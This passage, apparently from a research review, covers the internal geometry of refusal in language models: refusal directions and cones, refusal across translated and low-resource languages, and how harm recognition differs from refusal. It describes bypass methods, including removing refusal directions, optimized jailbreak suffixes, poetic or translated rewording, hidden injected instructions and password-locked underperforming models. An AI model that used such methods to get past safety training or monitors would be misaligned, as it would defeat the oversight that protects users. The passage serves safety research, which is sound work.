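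A difference between averages can also contain information unrelated to refusal. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examines a different kind of refusal, in which Qwen3-1.7B declines because it does not know the answer. The raw difference between averages also captured the topics of the questions and how recent their subjects were. A trained probe found a narrower direction, but this reflected the stock phrase about a knowledge cutoff that opens nearly all these refusals. A late-layer "refusal direction" may therefore represent the next few words of the answer more than any judgment about the request. Likewise, a prompt written as a poem might have a low projection on a direction that partly encodes "I'm sorry" only because the model is about to answer in rhyme.

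### Cones

Taking the difference between averages yields one direction per layer and token position, but other directions might also work. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by their effect on the model's behaviour. Adding more of a direction had to steadily raise the probability of refusal, and removing it had to end refusals without changing answers to harmless prompts. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, the search found directions that controlled refusal at least about as well as the difference between averages, with less damage to the model's other behaviour. For example, the drop in TruthfulQA score was about 40% smaller on average.

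They then looked for whole sets of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone consists of all the mixtures of several perpendicular unit vectors $b_1, \ldots, b_n$ with weights that are never negative:

$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \cdots + \lambda_n b_n, \qquad \lambda_i \geq 0,$$

leaving out the case where every weight is zero. A two-dimensional cone is a quarter of a plane, and a three-dimensional one resembles the corner of a room. Weights cannot be negative because the opposite of a refusal direction would work against refusal. To count as a refusal cone, every direction in it has to pass the tests for a refusal direction.

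Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. They sampled 256 directions from each cone and measured the effect of removing each one. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions had only a weak effect, and this happened at fewer dimensions in small models. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of additional dimensions levelled off at four. Even five dimensions are few compared with the thousands in an activation.

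A model with only one refusal direction can still have a cone of directions that make refusal more likely, so a cone does not by itself show that a model has several refusal mechanisms. In the toy example, refusal depends only on the projection onto $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$. Adding one unit of harmful content raises this projection by 0.6, adding one unit of plain-request form raises it by 0.8, and adding one unit of an equal mixture raises it by 0.99. Every direction between harmful content and plain-request form makes refusal more likely, so this two-dimensional cone passes the addition test. The removal test is stricter. Removing the harmful-content component from the plain request leaves a projection of 0.8, and the model answers. Removing the plain-form component leaves 1.2, and the model still refuses.

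Wollschläger and colleagues also tested whether the refusal directions were independent. Changing an activation along one direction does not change its component along a perpendicular direction at that layer, but it can in later layers. The researchers took a refusal direction perpendicular to the one computed from averages and found that removing either one reduced how strongly the other appeared in later layers. They proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence, under which removing one direction must leave the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer.

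Several directions per model met this criterion and still affected refusal more than random vectors did, although each additional direction had a weaker effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several independent directions together had a larger effect than removing one, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the averages-based direction. Wollschläger and colleagues take this as evidence of several distinct mechanisms, but it is also compatible with several inputs feeding a single later decision, since inputs to a sum are also independent of one another. Their search used target answers generated with the averages-based direction, so the new directions may partly reproduce its effects. They acknowledge that using the same targets throughout may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

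A single projection can also miss the effect of later layers. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports that a direction for a compliant persona suppresses refusal even though it is roughly perpendicular to the refusal direction, with a cosine of −0.180 in a Llama model and −0.279 in a Qwen model. The paper concludes that direct cancellation cannot account for the effect. That conclusion seems slightly too strong, because moving 10 units along the Qwen persona direction still lowers the projection onto the refusal direction by 2.8, and both cosines are larger in size than those with a random direction, which were below 0.045. But if some of the effect does arise in later layers, a restyled prompt could have an unchanged projection at the measured layer and still not be refused.

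### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models decline requests for many reasons other than harm. A question may be incomplete, need information that nobody has, or assume that the model has a body. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computes a separate direction for each of 11 prompt categories. Six concern safety, content policy or professional advice, two concern things the model cannot do, two concern incomplete or unanswerable questions, and one consists of harmless prompts that sound harmful. The paper uses Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, with at least 32 prompts to refuse and 32 to answer per category.

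In Gemma, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4–0.6, though a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. The directions for the safety categories were more similar to one another than to those for missing abilities and missing information. Joad and colleagues treat the directions as geometrically distinct, but the typical cosine is far above the value expected by chance, which is about 0.017 in Gemma's 3,584 dimensions.

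A cosine of 0.5 could come from a shared refusal component. If two directions each consist of the same core plus a tail of equal length, and core and tails are all perpendicular, their cosine is exactly 0.5. But the method could produce the same number without any shared core. For 10 of the 11 categories, Joad and colleagues subtracted the average of the same set of harmless prompts. Suppose the two category averages $a$ and $b$ and the harmless average $c$ each lie one unit from a common centre in unrelated directions. Then

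$$\cos(a - c,\; b - c) = \frac{c \cdot c}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2}} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

The typical cosine is therefore weak evidence for a shared refusal mechanism. The grouping of the safety categories is better evidence that something in the refused prompts matters, because all the groups used the same harmless set.

Joad and colleagues tested each of the 11 directions on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each set. Adding any one of the directions to Gemma's activations made it refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the harmless ones. They compare the effect to a single control knob, since adding any of the directions makes the model refuse more but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

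The direction for incomplete requests was an exception: it raised refusals of harmful prompts only to 65% in Llama and left them at 50% in Qwen. Also, when a model refuses nearly everything, differences between directions are hard to detect.

The directions affected how the models refused. Steering a model along the direction for requests that treat it as a person produced refusals with an emphasis on its not being human. The direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and the safety directions produced warnings about harm and the law.

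Removing directions gave different results. In Gemma, removing any one category's direction ended at most 14.1% of refusals in a test pool drawn from all categories, although removing some single directions ended a much larger share in Qwen. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories ended 81.1% of refusals in Gemma, 69.5% in Llama and 87.1% in Qwen. Joad and colleagues conclude that the categories share a substantial refusal component, which the mixture isolates.

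Some of these figures are hard to reconcile. The paper says safety refusals collapsed when the team removed a safety direction, but removing it ended only 1.8% of refusals in Gemma's mixed pool. Arditi and colleagues had also found a strong effect from one direction in the same Llama 3 8B. Their harmful prompts came from four datasets, so their average was also a mixture. An average over one narrow category probably keeps more of that category's topic and less of whatever the refusals have in common, which would explain why the broader averages worked better.

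### Looking inside the directions

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find out what the 11 directions share. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. If $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $z_j$ is its strength, the reconstruction (apart from a constant) is

$$\hat{x} = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + z_3 d_3 + \cdots$$

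with nearly all the strengths equal to zero. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction that uses few features. This is an attempt to undo superposition, using a dictionary with more entries than the activation has dimensions.

For each category, Joad and colleagues scored each feature by how much more often it was active just before a refusal than just before an answer to a harmless prompt. For example, a feature that is active before 90% of refusals and 15% of answers gets a score of 0.75. They kept the ten highest-scoring features. In Gemma and Llama, the only models for which suitable autoencoders existed, adding the average of these ten features' directions generally raised refusals much as the original refusal directions had. Random sets of features had much weaker and less regular effects.

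A small core of features appeared in the lists for all categories, while many others appeared in only one or a few. The core included features that seemed to concern harmful requests and prohibited content, and the others matched particular styles and subjects, such as legal disclaimers. This would explain why 11 different directions have much the same effect on whether the model refuses, since pushing along any of them activates the core features more strongly, and the other features change the wording of the refusal.

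The meanings of the core features are less certain. Joad and colleagues had a language model label them, and it labeled several shared features as being about harm when the examples came from safety data but about missing abilities when the examples came from other data. They also looked only at the token just before the answer, where features of the request are hard to tell apart from features of the coming refusal.

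*EmoRSS* (2026) applies a similar decomposition to the opposite problem, where emotional wording makes models refuse harmless requests. It measures how emotion shifts an activation within the space spanned by the autoencoder features most closely aligned with a refusal direction. The same method could measure the effect of verse.

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested how many directions are needed to control refusal in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B. They call a behaviour one-dimensional if a single direction can both cause and suppress it, and further directions add little. Refusal of harmful requests met that standard in both models. Three statistical methods gave different directions, and at least two of these worked well in each model, as one would expect if a cone of directions controls refusal.

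By contrast, when the researchers instructed the models to refuse everything, including a harmless question about nuclear fission and fusion, removing as many as five directions did not reliably suppress the refusals. The removal had little effect in Llama and damaged the text in Qwen. Removing directions computed from harmful requests also did little to suppress these refusals. Wang and colleagues conclude that refusal has no single geometry across contexts. However, they computed the safety directions from prompts, and the directions for general refusal from the last token of prompts together with finished answers. By that point the model has already refused, so the method may have missed the activations that led to the refusal, which may partly explain the result for general refusal.

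### The shape of many activations together

The studies so far describe refusal using directions. Persistent homology describes the shape of a whole set of points, such as the activations of a thousand prompts, without using directions. It connects every pair of points closer than some distance $\varepsilon$ and fills in a triangle whenever three points are all connected to one another. As $\varepsilon$ grows from zero, the method records the distances at which separate clusters merge and loops appear and then fill in.

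Four points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1 are separate pieces while $\varepsilon$ is below 1. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the sides connect, leaving a single piece with a loop around an empty middle. At $\varepsilon = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ the diagonals connect too, triangles fill the square and the loop disappears. A loop that lasts over a wide range of $\varepsilon$ reflects a large feature of the data, while one that closes almost immediately is often noise. The method uses only distances between points, so rotating the whole set doesn't change the result, and researchers can compare models that have no axes in common.

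Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, studied the shape of activations in six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. They mainly used user requests combined with retrieved documents, some of which contained a hidden instruction from an attacker. They compared repeated samples of 4,096 activations with and without these instructions. With hidden instructions, the points were farther apart and formed fewer loops, but the loops persisted over a wider range of distance scales. In Llama 3 70B, the number of loops followed no consistent trend across layers, and two smaller models did not fit part of the pattern at their last layer. Results were similar for two models that the researchers had trained to underperform unless a prompt contained a password.

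Fay and colleagues call the pattern topological compression, although the points are more spread out. A classifier that used summaries of these shapes separated the two kinds of sample perfectly. Linear classifiers did nearly as well in most layers, and the best of them were also perfect from layer 8 of Mistral 7B onward. The linear classifiers had the harder task because they classified each activation separately, whereas the shape classifier used thousands of activations at a time.

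The study is only indirectly relevant to the map analogy. Hidden instructions add a second task to a text, whereas a poem rewords one request, and a mixture of tasks may spread activations out whether or not safety is involved. The shape also describes the sample as a whole, so it cannot show whether the model will refuse a particular prompt. A further analysis is more relevant to refusal. When a model refused the hidden instruction, the activations near that prompt varied mostly along one direction, whereas for instructions it carried out or ignored, the variation in the middle layers spread over more directions. Refused cases may therefore lie in a tighter part of the space.

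### Do refused and answered requests lie in separate regions?

Xu tested the idea of regions directly in *The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, a short paper on the website of Dartmouth's mathematics department. Xu gave 800 harmless and 800 harmful requests to Llama 3.2 1B. Each harmful request included added text that a search had optimized to get an answer, but the model still refused 752 of them and answered 47. For each response, Xu averaged the activations of the first eight tokens and measured the distance from that average to the five nearest examples of each kind of response in a training set.

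Refused test cases formed a compact cluster, but the harmful cases that the model answered were too scattered to count as a region. If the two groups occupied separate regions, each case should lie closest to its own kind. Refused cases did, at an average distance of 1.33 from other refusals. Answered harmful cases lay 2.98 from each other and 2.91 from refusals, so they were slightly closer to the refusals.

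Xu nevertheless built a detector that compared the two distances, and it ranked cases well, with an AUC of 0.96. Its accuracy was 88%, lower than the 94% it would have scored by always predicting "refused", since 226 of the 240 test cases were refusals. Going by Xu's figures, the detector identified 13 of the 14 answered cases but also flagged 27 refusals by mistake. Its precision–recall score, which drops when a detector raises many false alarms, was 0.587 out of 1.

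Some of the separation is probably trivial, because the activations come from the response, and a response that begins with an apology will differ from one that begins with "Sure". Refusals tend to open with the same few phrases, which would also explain why they cluster so tightly. The map explanation concerns what happens before the first word of the answer, but these activations come later. Xu set aside earlier attempts to study prompts because differences in format might distort the result.

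Xu also tried moving activations toward the refused cluster. At one strength, the model stopped giving harmful answers to 11 of the 14 requests it had previously answered, and it still answered all 50 harmless requests normally. Fourteen cases are too few for a firm estimate. The added vector was the difference between two averages, so the experiment supports a refusal direction as much as a refusal region.

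### Direction, cone or region

A threshold along one direction and a bounded region can give different results for restyled requests. Suppose the model in the toy example refused only requests within 2.5 units of the plain harmful request. It would answer the second verse version, which is 3 units away, even though that version's projection is still 2.0, high enough for the threshold to trigger a refusal. It would refuse the slightly reworded request, which is 1.5 units away but would get an answer under the threshold rule because its projection is too low.

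The intervention results support a threshold rather than a bounded region. If refusal came from a bounded region, pushing an activation far enough in one direction should move it out the other side of the region, and refusals should become less frequent again. Wollschläger and colleagues, and Joad and colleagues, found instead that refusals kept increasing with the size of the push until the models refused almost everything. Very large pushes break the model, so these experiments can't test the pattern indefinitely. The clusters in Xu's data and in the work of Fay and colleagues show where refused cases tend to lie, but not whether their location causes the refusal.

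"Cone" more accurately describes the set of changes that control refusal, since several different directions work and some of them meet a strict test of independence. The term is less useful for predicting how the model will respond to a particular prompt, because directions that work equally well as interventions can give different readings of the same poem, and none of these studies shows how a model combines them.

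For harmful requests to chat models that answer without reasoning first, the evidence best supports describing refusal as a direction, provided that means one good direction among several. This description fits reasoning models less well and fails for refusals that come from a general instruction to decline. It also changes the map analogy, because a poem only has to land on the side of a line where the model answers, not in a district without alarms. Since later layers can link directions that were perpendicular in earlier layers, a fair test on verse would measure several refusal directions at several layers and compare each measurement with the model's response.

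## The same request in different languages

Several teams have already made this kind of comparison with translated prompts. Translation changes wording more thoroughly than verse does. For example, "How do I repot a fern?" and its German version, "Wie topfe ich einen Farn um?", share no words. A translation is also easier to check than a poem, because a researcher can translate it back and compare it with the original. Models refuse about as reliably in some languages as in English and hardly at all in others. This suggests that unfamiliar wording alone is not enough to prevent refusal, since translation would then prevent it in nearly every language.

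### Concepts shared across languages

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* that models represent inputs with the same meaning near one another in their middle layers, whatever the language. They ran 5,260 professionally translated pairs of English and Chinese sentences through four models. Llama-2 and Llama-3 were trained mostly on English, Baichuan-2 mostly on Chinese, and BLOOM on a more even mixture of languages. At each layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the last-token activations of the two sentences and subtracted the average for non-matching pairs. In all four models, translations had more similar activations than non-matching sentences, most clearly in the middle layers.

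A comparison with random sentences is easy to pass, because a shared topic is enough. Wu and colleagues ran a stricter test on 2,233 English sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake", each paired with a formal notation of who did what to whom. Swapping the two names in the notation changes its meaning but keeps the same words. The sentences' activations were closer to those of the correct notation than to those of the swapped one, although BLOOM did little better than chance. So at least some models' activations reflect how words fit together, which matters for refusal because harmful and harmless requests can use nearly the same words.

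Wu and colleagues tested which language the middle layers resemble using the logit lens, which applies the model's final word-prediction step to an activation from an earlier layer. They gave Llama-3 8B the openings of 1,000 Chinese texts. From about layer 17 to layer 31, the activations were closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word. In Baichuan-2, English text instead passed through a stage closer to Chinese, and BLOOM showed no clear intermediate language.

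The team also tested whether the models use this shared space. They took the difference between Llama-3's activations for the English words "Good" and "Bad" and added it to the model's activations while it continued Spanish or Chinese texts. This changed the sentiment of the continuations about as well as using words from the text's own language did.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar result in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and traced the internal features that influenced its answer. In all three languages, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness activated a feature for largeness, which later steps turned into a word in the language of the prompt. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku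 as in a smaller model. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages. They also found highly similar features across languages, with language-specific processing emerging in later layers.

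These studies are stronger evidence that meaning has a location than the comparison of scientific fields was, because the translated sentences have the same content but share almost no words. However, pretraining alone could produce a concept of smallness that is shared across languages. Safety training may not affect the model's behavior in every language, so refusal has to be tested separately.

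### Nearly parallel refusal directions

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, used Google Translate to translate Arditi and colleagues' harmful and harmless prompts into 13 other languages. For most of these languages, they checked the harmful prompts by translating them back and scoring how closely the meaning matched the original. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, Dutch scored 91, Thai 82 and the West African language Yoruba 72. A low score may reflect an error in either translation.

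Researchers gave three models 572 harmful requests in each language, translated the answers back into English and used an automated classifier, WildGuard, to detect refusals. Gemma 2 9B failed to refuse 0.4% of the requests in English, 1.4% in German and 56.6% in Yoruba. An answer did not have to be useful to count as compliance, so a muddled reply to a request that the model barely understood would also count.

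Wang and colleagues call a language safety-aligned for a given model if the model reliably refuses harmful requests in it. They computed a refusal direction for each language from the difference between averages, and found that the directions for safety-aligned languages were nearly parallel. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine similarity between them peaked around layer 12. Removing the direction computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts raised compliance to about 90% or more across the safety-aligned languages. Adding the English direction in Gemma cut compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. The Yoruba direction transferred poorly to other languages.

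Before computing these directions, the team discarded harmful prompts that the model was unlikely to refuse. The parallel directions therefore show that when a model refuses in German or Thai, it does so in much the same way as in English. They don't show why it answers other harmful requests in those languages.

For that, Wang and colleagues turned to how well harmful and harmless prompts separate, using the silhouette score. If a prompt's average distance is $a$ from the other prompts in its own group and $b$ from those in the other group, its score is

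$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}.$$

A harmful prompt that lies 6 units from other harmful prompts and 10 from harmless ones scores 0.4. A prompt equally far from both groups scores 0. The table gives the average scores for Llama 3.1 8B beside its compliance rates.

| Language | Harmful requests not refused | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.496 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.218 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.241 |
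| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.227 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.317 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the failures outside English to poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts, and English does have the highest separation score. Among the other four languages, however, compliance is by far the highest in Yoruba, which has the best separation, and lowest in German, which has the worst. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact group, which raises the score. Harmful and harmless prompts can also be well separated while both lie on the side of the threshold where the model answers.

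Wang and colleagues provide better evidence from an intervention. In two-dimensional plots, the harmful prompts that the models answered lay between the refused prompts and the harmless ones. The researchers subtracted the difference between the answered and refused averages from the activations of answered prompts. In six languages, compliance among those prompts fell from 100% to 25% or less. This comes close to the test needed for the map explanation, which is to restore what a reworded prompt has lost and check whether the refusal returns. But a strong enough push toward refusal also makes models refuse harmless requests, so the result does not show that translation had removed this component.

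### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only language in that study with very few resources for language technology. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik (a close relative of Persian), repeating the same procedure on one model, Qwen2.5-14B. Ivanova reviewed the machine translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, so the check was weakest for Bashkir.

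The model failed to refuse 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. At layer 30, the layer used for the English direction, only the Belarusian direction aligned closely with the English one. The Bashkir direction had a cosine of about −0.01 with the English direction, as two random directions would. The silhouette scores fell from 0.356 in English to 0.169 in Belarusian and 0.046 in Bashkir. Yoruba scored 0.085, compared with 0.288 in the smaller Qwen2.5-7B that Wang and colleagues used. These scores may therefore not carry over even between related models.

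Ivanova then removed each language's direction and measured compliance in all four languages.

| Direction removed | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

High figures in the last two columns are hard to interpret because the model was already answering nearly everything in Bashkir and Tajik. Ivanova therefore calculated how much of the possible increase each intervention achieved:

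$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}.$$

Removing the English direction raised compliance on Bashkir prompts from 0.879 to 0.977, so $\Delta = 0.098/0.121 \approx 0.81$. Removing the Bashkir direction gave $\Delta = -1.30$ on Bashkir prompts. The model refused more often, although removing a refusal direction should make it refuse less.

Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions do not reliably affect refusal in any of the languages tested. That seems too strong for Tajik. Removing its direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%, which gives $\Delta = 0.63$ by the same formula, and in English $\Delta$ was 0.30. The Tajik direction apparently contains part of what the model uses to refuse in other languages, even though removing it changes nothing in Tajik.

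Adding the English direction also reduced compliance in languages where the model rarely refuses, to 1% in Belarusian, 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. Later layers can therefore produce refusals for many Bashkir prompts when they receive the English signal, but for some reason the Bashkir words seldom produce that signal on their own.

Bashkir's cosine with English peaked at about layers 35 to 40, and Tajik's at about layers 20 to 25. Ivanova takes this as a sign that the model encodes refusal at a different depth in these languages. But a peak shows only that the averages differ in a similar way at that layer, not that the model uses the difference. The Bashkir peak comes so late that it could partly reflect the opening words of an occasional refusal.

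### Harm that a probe can read and refusal does not follow

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, tested whether models fail to represent harmfulness in these languages or represent it but don't refuse. They translated 385 harmful prompts into 17 languages besides English. Each prompt had a harmless counterpart with the same structure and length, which makes it harder for a probe to rely on those features. They recorded activations at the last token before the answer in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya Expanse 8B.

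Probes trained to tell harmful from harmless prompts reached an AUC of at least 0.85 from the early layers onward in English and 12 other languages, including Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili. In Yoruba and Zulu, the AUC fell towards chance in the late layers. In Guaraní, the silhouette scores were near zero or negative throughout.

The languages in the Turkish group are the most informative, because the models often answered harmful requests in them even though a probe could still detect the harm. Ifebi and colleagues attribute this to "subthreshold activation", meaning that the projection onto the English refusal direction is too small to trigger refusal.

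For support, they measured the angle between their probes' directions for English and for each other language. It was 40 to 65 degrees for well-resourced languages and about 85 to 90 degrees for those with the least training data. These angles are hard to interpret without a baseline, because with 770 prompts and several thousand dimensions, many different boundaries fit the data equally well. Two probes trained on separate halves of the English prompts might also have noticeably different directions.

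Ifebi and colleagues also looked for refusal cones that work across languages. For each of five perpendicular directions, they measured the margin, which is how much further harmful prompts extended along the direction than harmless ones did. In Qwen, the main direction had a margin of 9.7 in English and an average of 5.3 in other languages. The corresponding figures were 6.1 and 3.8 in Aya, and 2.8 and 0.75 in Llama. For the lowest-resource languages, the margin was close to zero. The other four directions had margins near zero or below outside English. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that refusal is effectively one-dimensional across languages. However, they fitted these cones to recorded activations, whereas Wollschläger and colleagues had selected directions by their effect on the model's answers.

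Languages with a stronger harm signal tended to have a weaker refusal signal in Aya and Llama (correlations of −0.79 and −0.68), but a stronger one in Qwen (+0.53). Ifebi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence linking the geometry to the models' behaviour is correlational. A direct test would be to transplant activations from an English run into a run in another language and check whether this restored refusal.

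### What a cosine near zero can mean

The findings that refusal directions are nearly parallel and that Bashkir's is unrelated to English's need not conflict, since they concern different languages and models. But "unrelated at layer 30" could describe several failures. Suppose refusal depends only on the first coordinate at layer 30 and requires the harmful average to exceed the harmless one by at least 5 there. The table gives the difference between the two averages in five imaginary languages.

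| Language | Difference at layer 30 | Difference at layer 38 | Cosine with English at layer 30 | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | 1 | Yes |
| Signal too weak | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | 1 | No |
| Signal missing | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Undefined | No |
| Signal too late | (0, 0) | (10, 0) | Undefined | No |
| Signal in another direction | (0, 10) | (0, 10) | 0 | No |

A high cosine therefore does not guarantee refusal. In real data, the undefined cosines would be near zero, because the averages always differ by some random amount.

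That random amount can also hide a weak signal. Qwen2.5-14B has 5,120 dimensions, and the procedure averages 128 prompts of each kind. If every coordinate varied independently by about one unit from prompt to prompt, the difference between the averages would contain a random error of length

$$\sqrt{5120 \times \frac{2}{128}} = \sqrt{80} \approx 8.9.$$

For a true difference of length 20, the measured direction would have a cosine of $20/\sqrt{400 + 80} \approx 0.91$ with the true one, but for a true difference of length 2, the cosine would be only $2/\sqrt{4 + 80} \approx 0.22$. A signal that points in exactly the same direction as the English one can therefore have a low measured cosine with it because it is weak. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so the actual figures will differ. But harmful and harmless prompts overlap heavily in Bashkir, and a weak signal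 could explain at least part of the low cosine between the Bashkir and English directions.

Each failure calls for a different remedy. If the signal is missing, as it may be in Guaraní, amplifying the refusal direction cannot help the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If the signal lies in another direction, the proposed explanation for Hindi and Turkish, training could connect it to refusal. If the signal appears late, the model might still stop after it has begun to answer. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to measure the signal's length as well as its angle, train probes at every layer, and intervene at the layers where a probe succeeds. A comparison at one layer assumes that the model reaches the same stage of processing at the same depth in every language, which may be wrong for a language whose words the tokenizer splits into many small pieces.

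### From translation to verse

Gemma refuses more than 98% of harmful requests in German, even though translation changes nearly every token. This rules out the simplest version of the geometric explanation, in which any wording far from the English training examples escapes refusal.

Rewriting a request as a poem could still lower its projection on the refusal direction, because a poem may change how direct the request is and what kind of answer it seems to call for. Translation preserves both, so a blunt request for instructions is still blunt in German. If the refusal direction partly encodes the form of a plain request, as in the toy example with three axes, verse could remove that part of the projection, while translation would leave it in place.

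The failures in Bashkir and Yoruba also may not generalize to English poetry. They may come from a poor grasp of the language or from poor translations, whereas models are trained on plenty of English verse. Metaphor poses a different problem, because it can hide what a request is about even when every word is familiar. If a harmful poem has a low projection on the refusal direction, researchers need a separate measurement of harmfulness to find out whether the model failed to represent the harm or represented it and answered anyway.

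## Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

We can call the first possibility a recognition failure and the second a refusal failure. To tell them apart, researchers need to measure a request's projection on a harmfulness direction, which separates requests the model represents as harmful from those it represents as harmless, whether or not it refuses them.

| Case | Harmfulness projection | Refusal projection | Response |
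|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request in plain words | High | High | Refusal |
| Recognition failure | Low | Low | Answer |
| Refusal failure | High | Low | Answer |
| Harmless request refused by mistake | Low | High | Refusal |

In the three-axis toy example, the first verse version was a refusal failure because it kept all its harmful content and lost only the form of a plain request.

Interventions should also affect the two failures differently. After a recognition failure, raising the harmfulness projection should restore the refusal, because the steps that lead from recognising harm to refusing still work. After a refusal failure, the model already represents the harm, so raising the projection further may do little, and the intervention has to act on refusal itself. A monitor that reads harmfulness from activations would catch refusal failures but miss recognition failures.

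### Two positions in the prompt

The most direct evidence that models represent harm and refusal separately comes from Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They studied chat versions of Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B. The chat format of these models adds a few fixed tokens after the user's request to mark where the request ends and the answer begins. They recorded activations at the last token of the request, such as the question mark in "How do I repot a fern?", and at the last of the fixed tokens.

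Leaving out the fixed tokens that follow a request reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2, from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama-3 and from 98.0% to 81.3% in Qwen2. This suggests that part of the refusal forms only after the request has ended, though the drop may also reflect that the models had rarely seen chats without these tokens in training.

Most harmful requests get a refusal and most harmless ones get an answer, so ordinary examples can't show which of the two properties an activation reflects. The informative cases are harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses, such as a question about how to "kill" the lights in a room. Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations of refused harmful requests ($\mu_{\text{RH}}$) and of answered harmless requests ($\mu_{\text{AH}}$) at each layer and position, and scored each unusual case by

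$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{RH}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{AH}}).$$

If an activation has a cosine of 0.8 with the first average and 0.6 with the second, its score is 0.2, so it counts as closer to the refused harmful requests.

At the last token of the request, the harmful requests that the model had answered mostly scored above zero and the harmless ones it had refused scored below, so the score reflected whether the request was harmful. At the last fixed token the signs reversed, and the score reflected whether the model had refused. In Llama-2 this reversal appeared only in the later layers. The team also checked the neighbouring tokens, but the score matched harmfulness for both groups in all three models only at the last token of the request.

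The harmful requests that the models answered came largely from a different dataset than those they refused, because the models refused nearly everything in the usual test sets. A difference in subject matter could therefore have affected the scores. But to explain the results, it would have had to push the scores in opposite directions at two positions only a few tokens apart, which seems unlikely.

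### A question on which the two directions disagree

Subtracting the averages at the last token of the request gives the harmfulness direction, and subtracting them at the last fixed token gives a refusal direction like the one Arditi and colleagues used. In Llama-2, the average cosine between the two was about 0.1. That is about six times the typical chance value, so the directions are probably related, but they are 84 degrees apart.

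Adding either direction to the activations of harmless requests made the models refuse. Llama-3 refused up to 94% of these requests with the harmfulness direction and up to 100% with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. Like the causal tests of Arditi and colleagues, these results do not show whether the directions do different things.

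Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which representing harm and refusing would lead to opposite replies. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The correct reply to a harmless request is "No", even though it sounds like a refusal. The table shows the general pattern, and the paper's main example is Qwen2.

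| Request | Change to the activations | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | "No" |
| Harmless | Add harmfulness direction | Shifts to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Add refusal direction | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmful | None | "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Subtract harmfulness direction | Shifts to "No" |
| Harmful | Subtract refusal direction | Mostly stays "Certainly" |

The harmfulness direction changed the model's judgment of the request, while the refusal direction seemed to affect the wording of the reply. For example, subtracting the refusal direction from harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly", the reply that indicated a harmful request. If the subtraction had made the requests seem less harmful, the model should have replied "No". The result makes sense if the subtraction made the model less inclined to say "No".

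However, the researchers added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question about harm, while they added the refusal direction to every token, including the fixed ones. The refusal direction could therefore have pushed the reply towards "No" even if the model had also come to represent the request as harmful. In an appendix experiment that partly addresses this, the researchers added the refusal direction only to the request's tokens, and the replies hardly changed. So the refusal direction has little effect of any kind at the tokens where the harmfulness direction alters the judgment.

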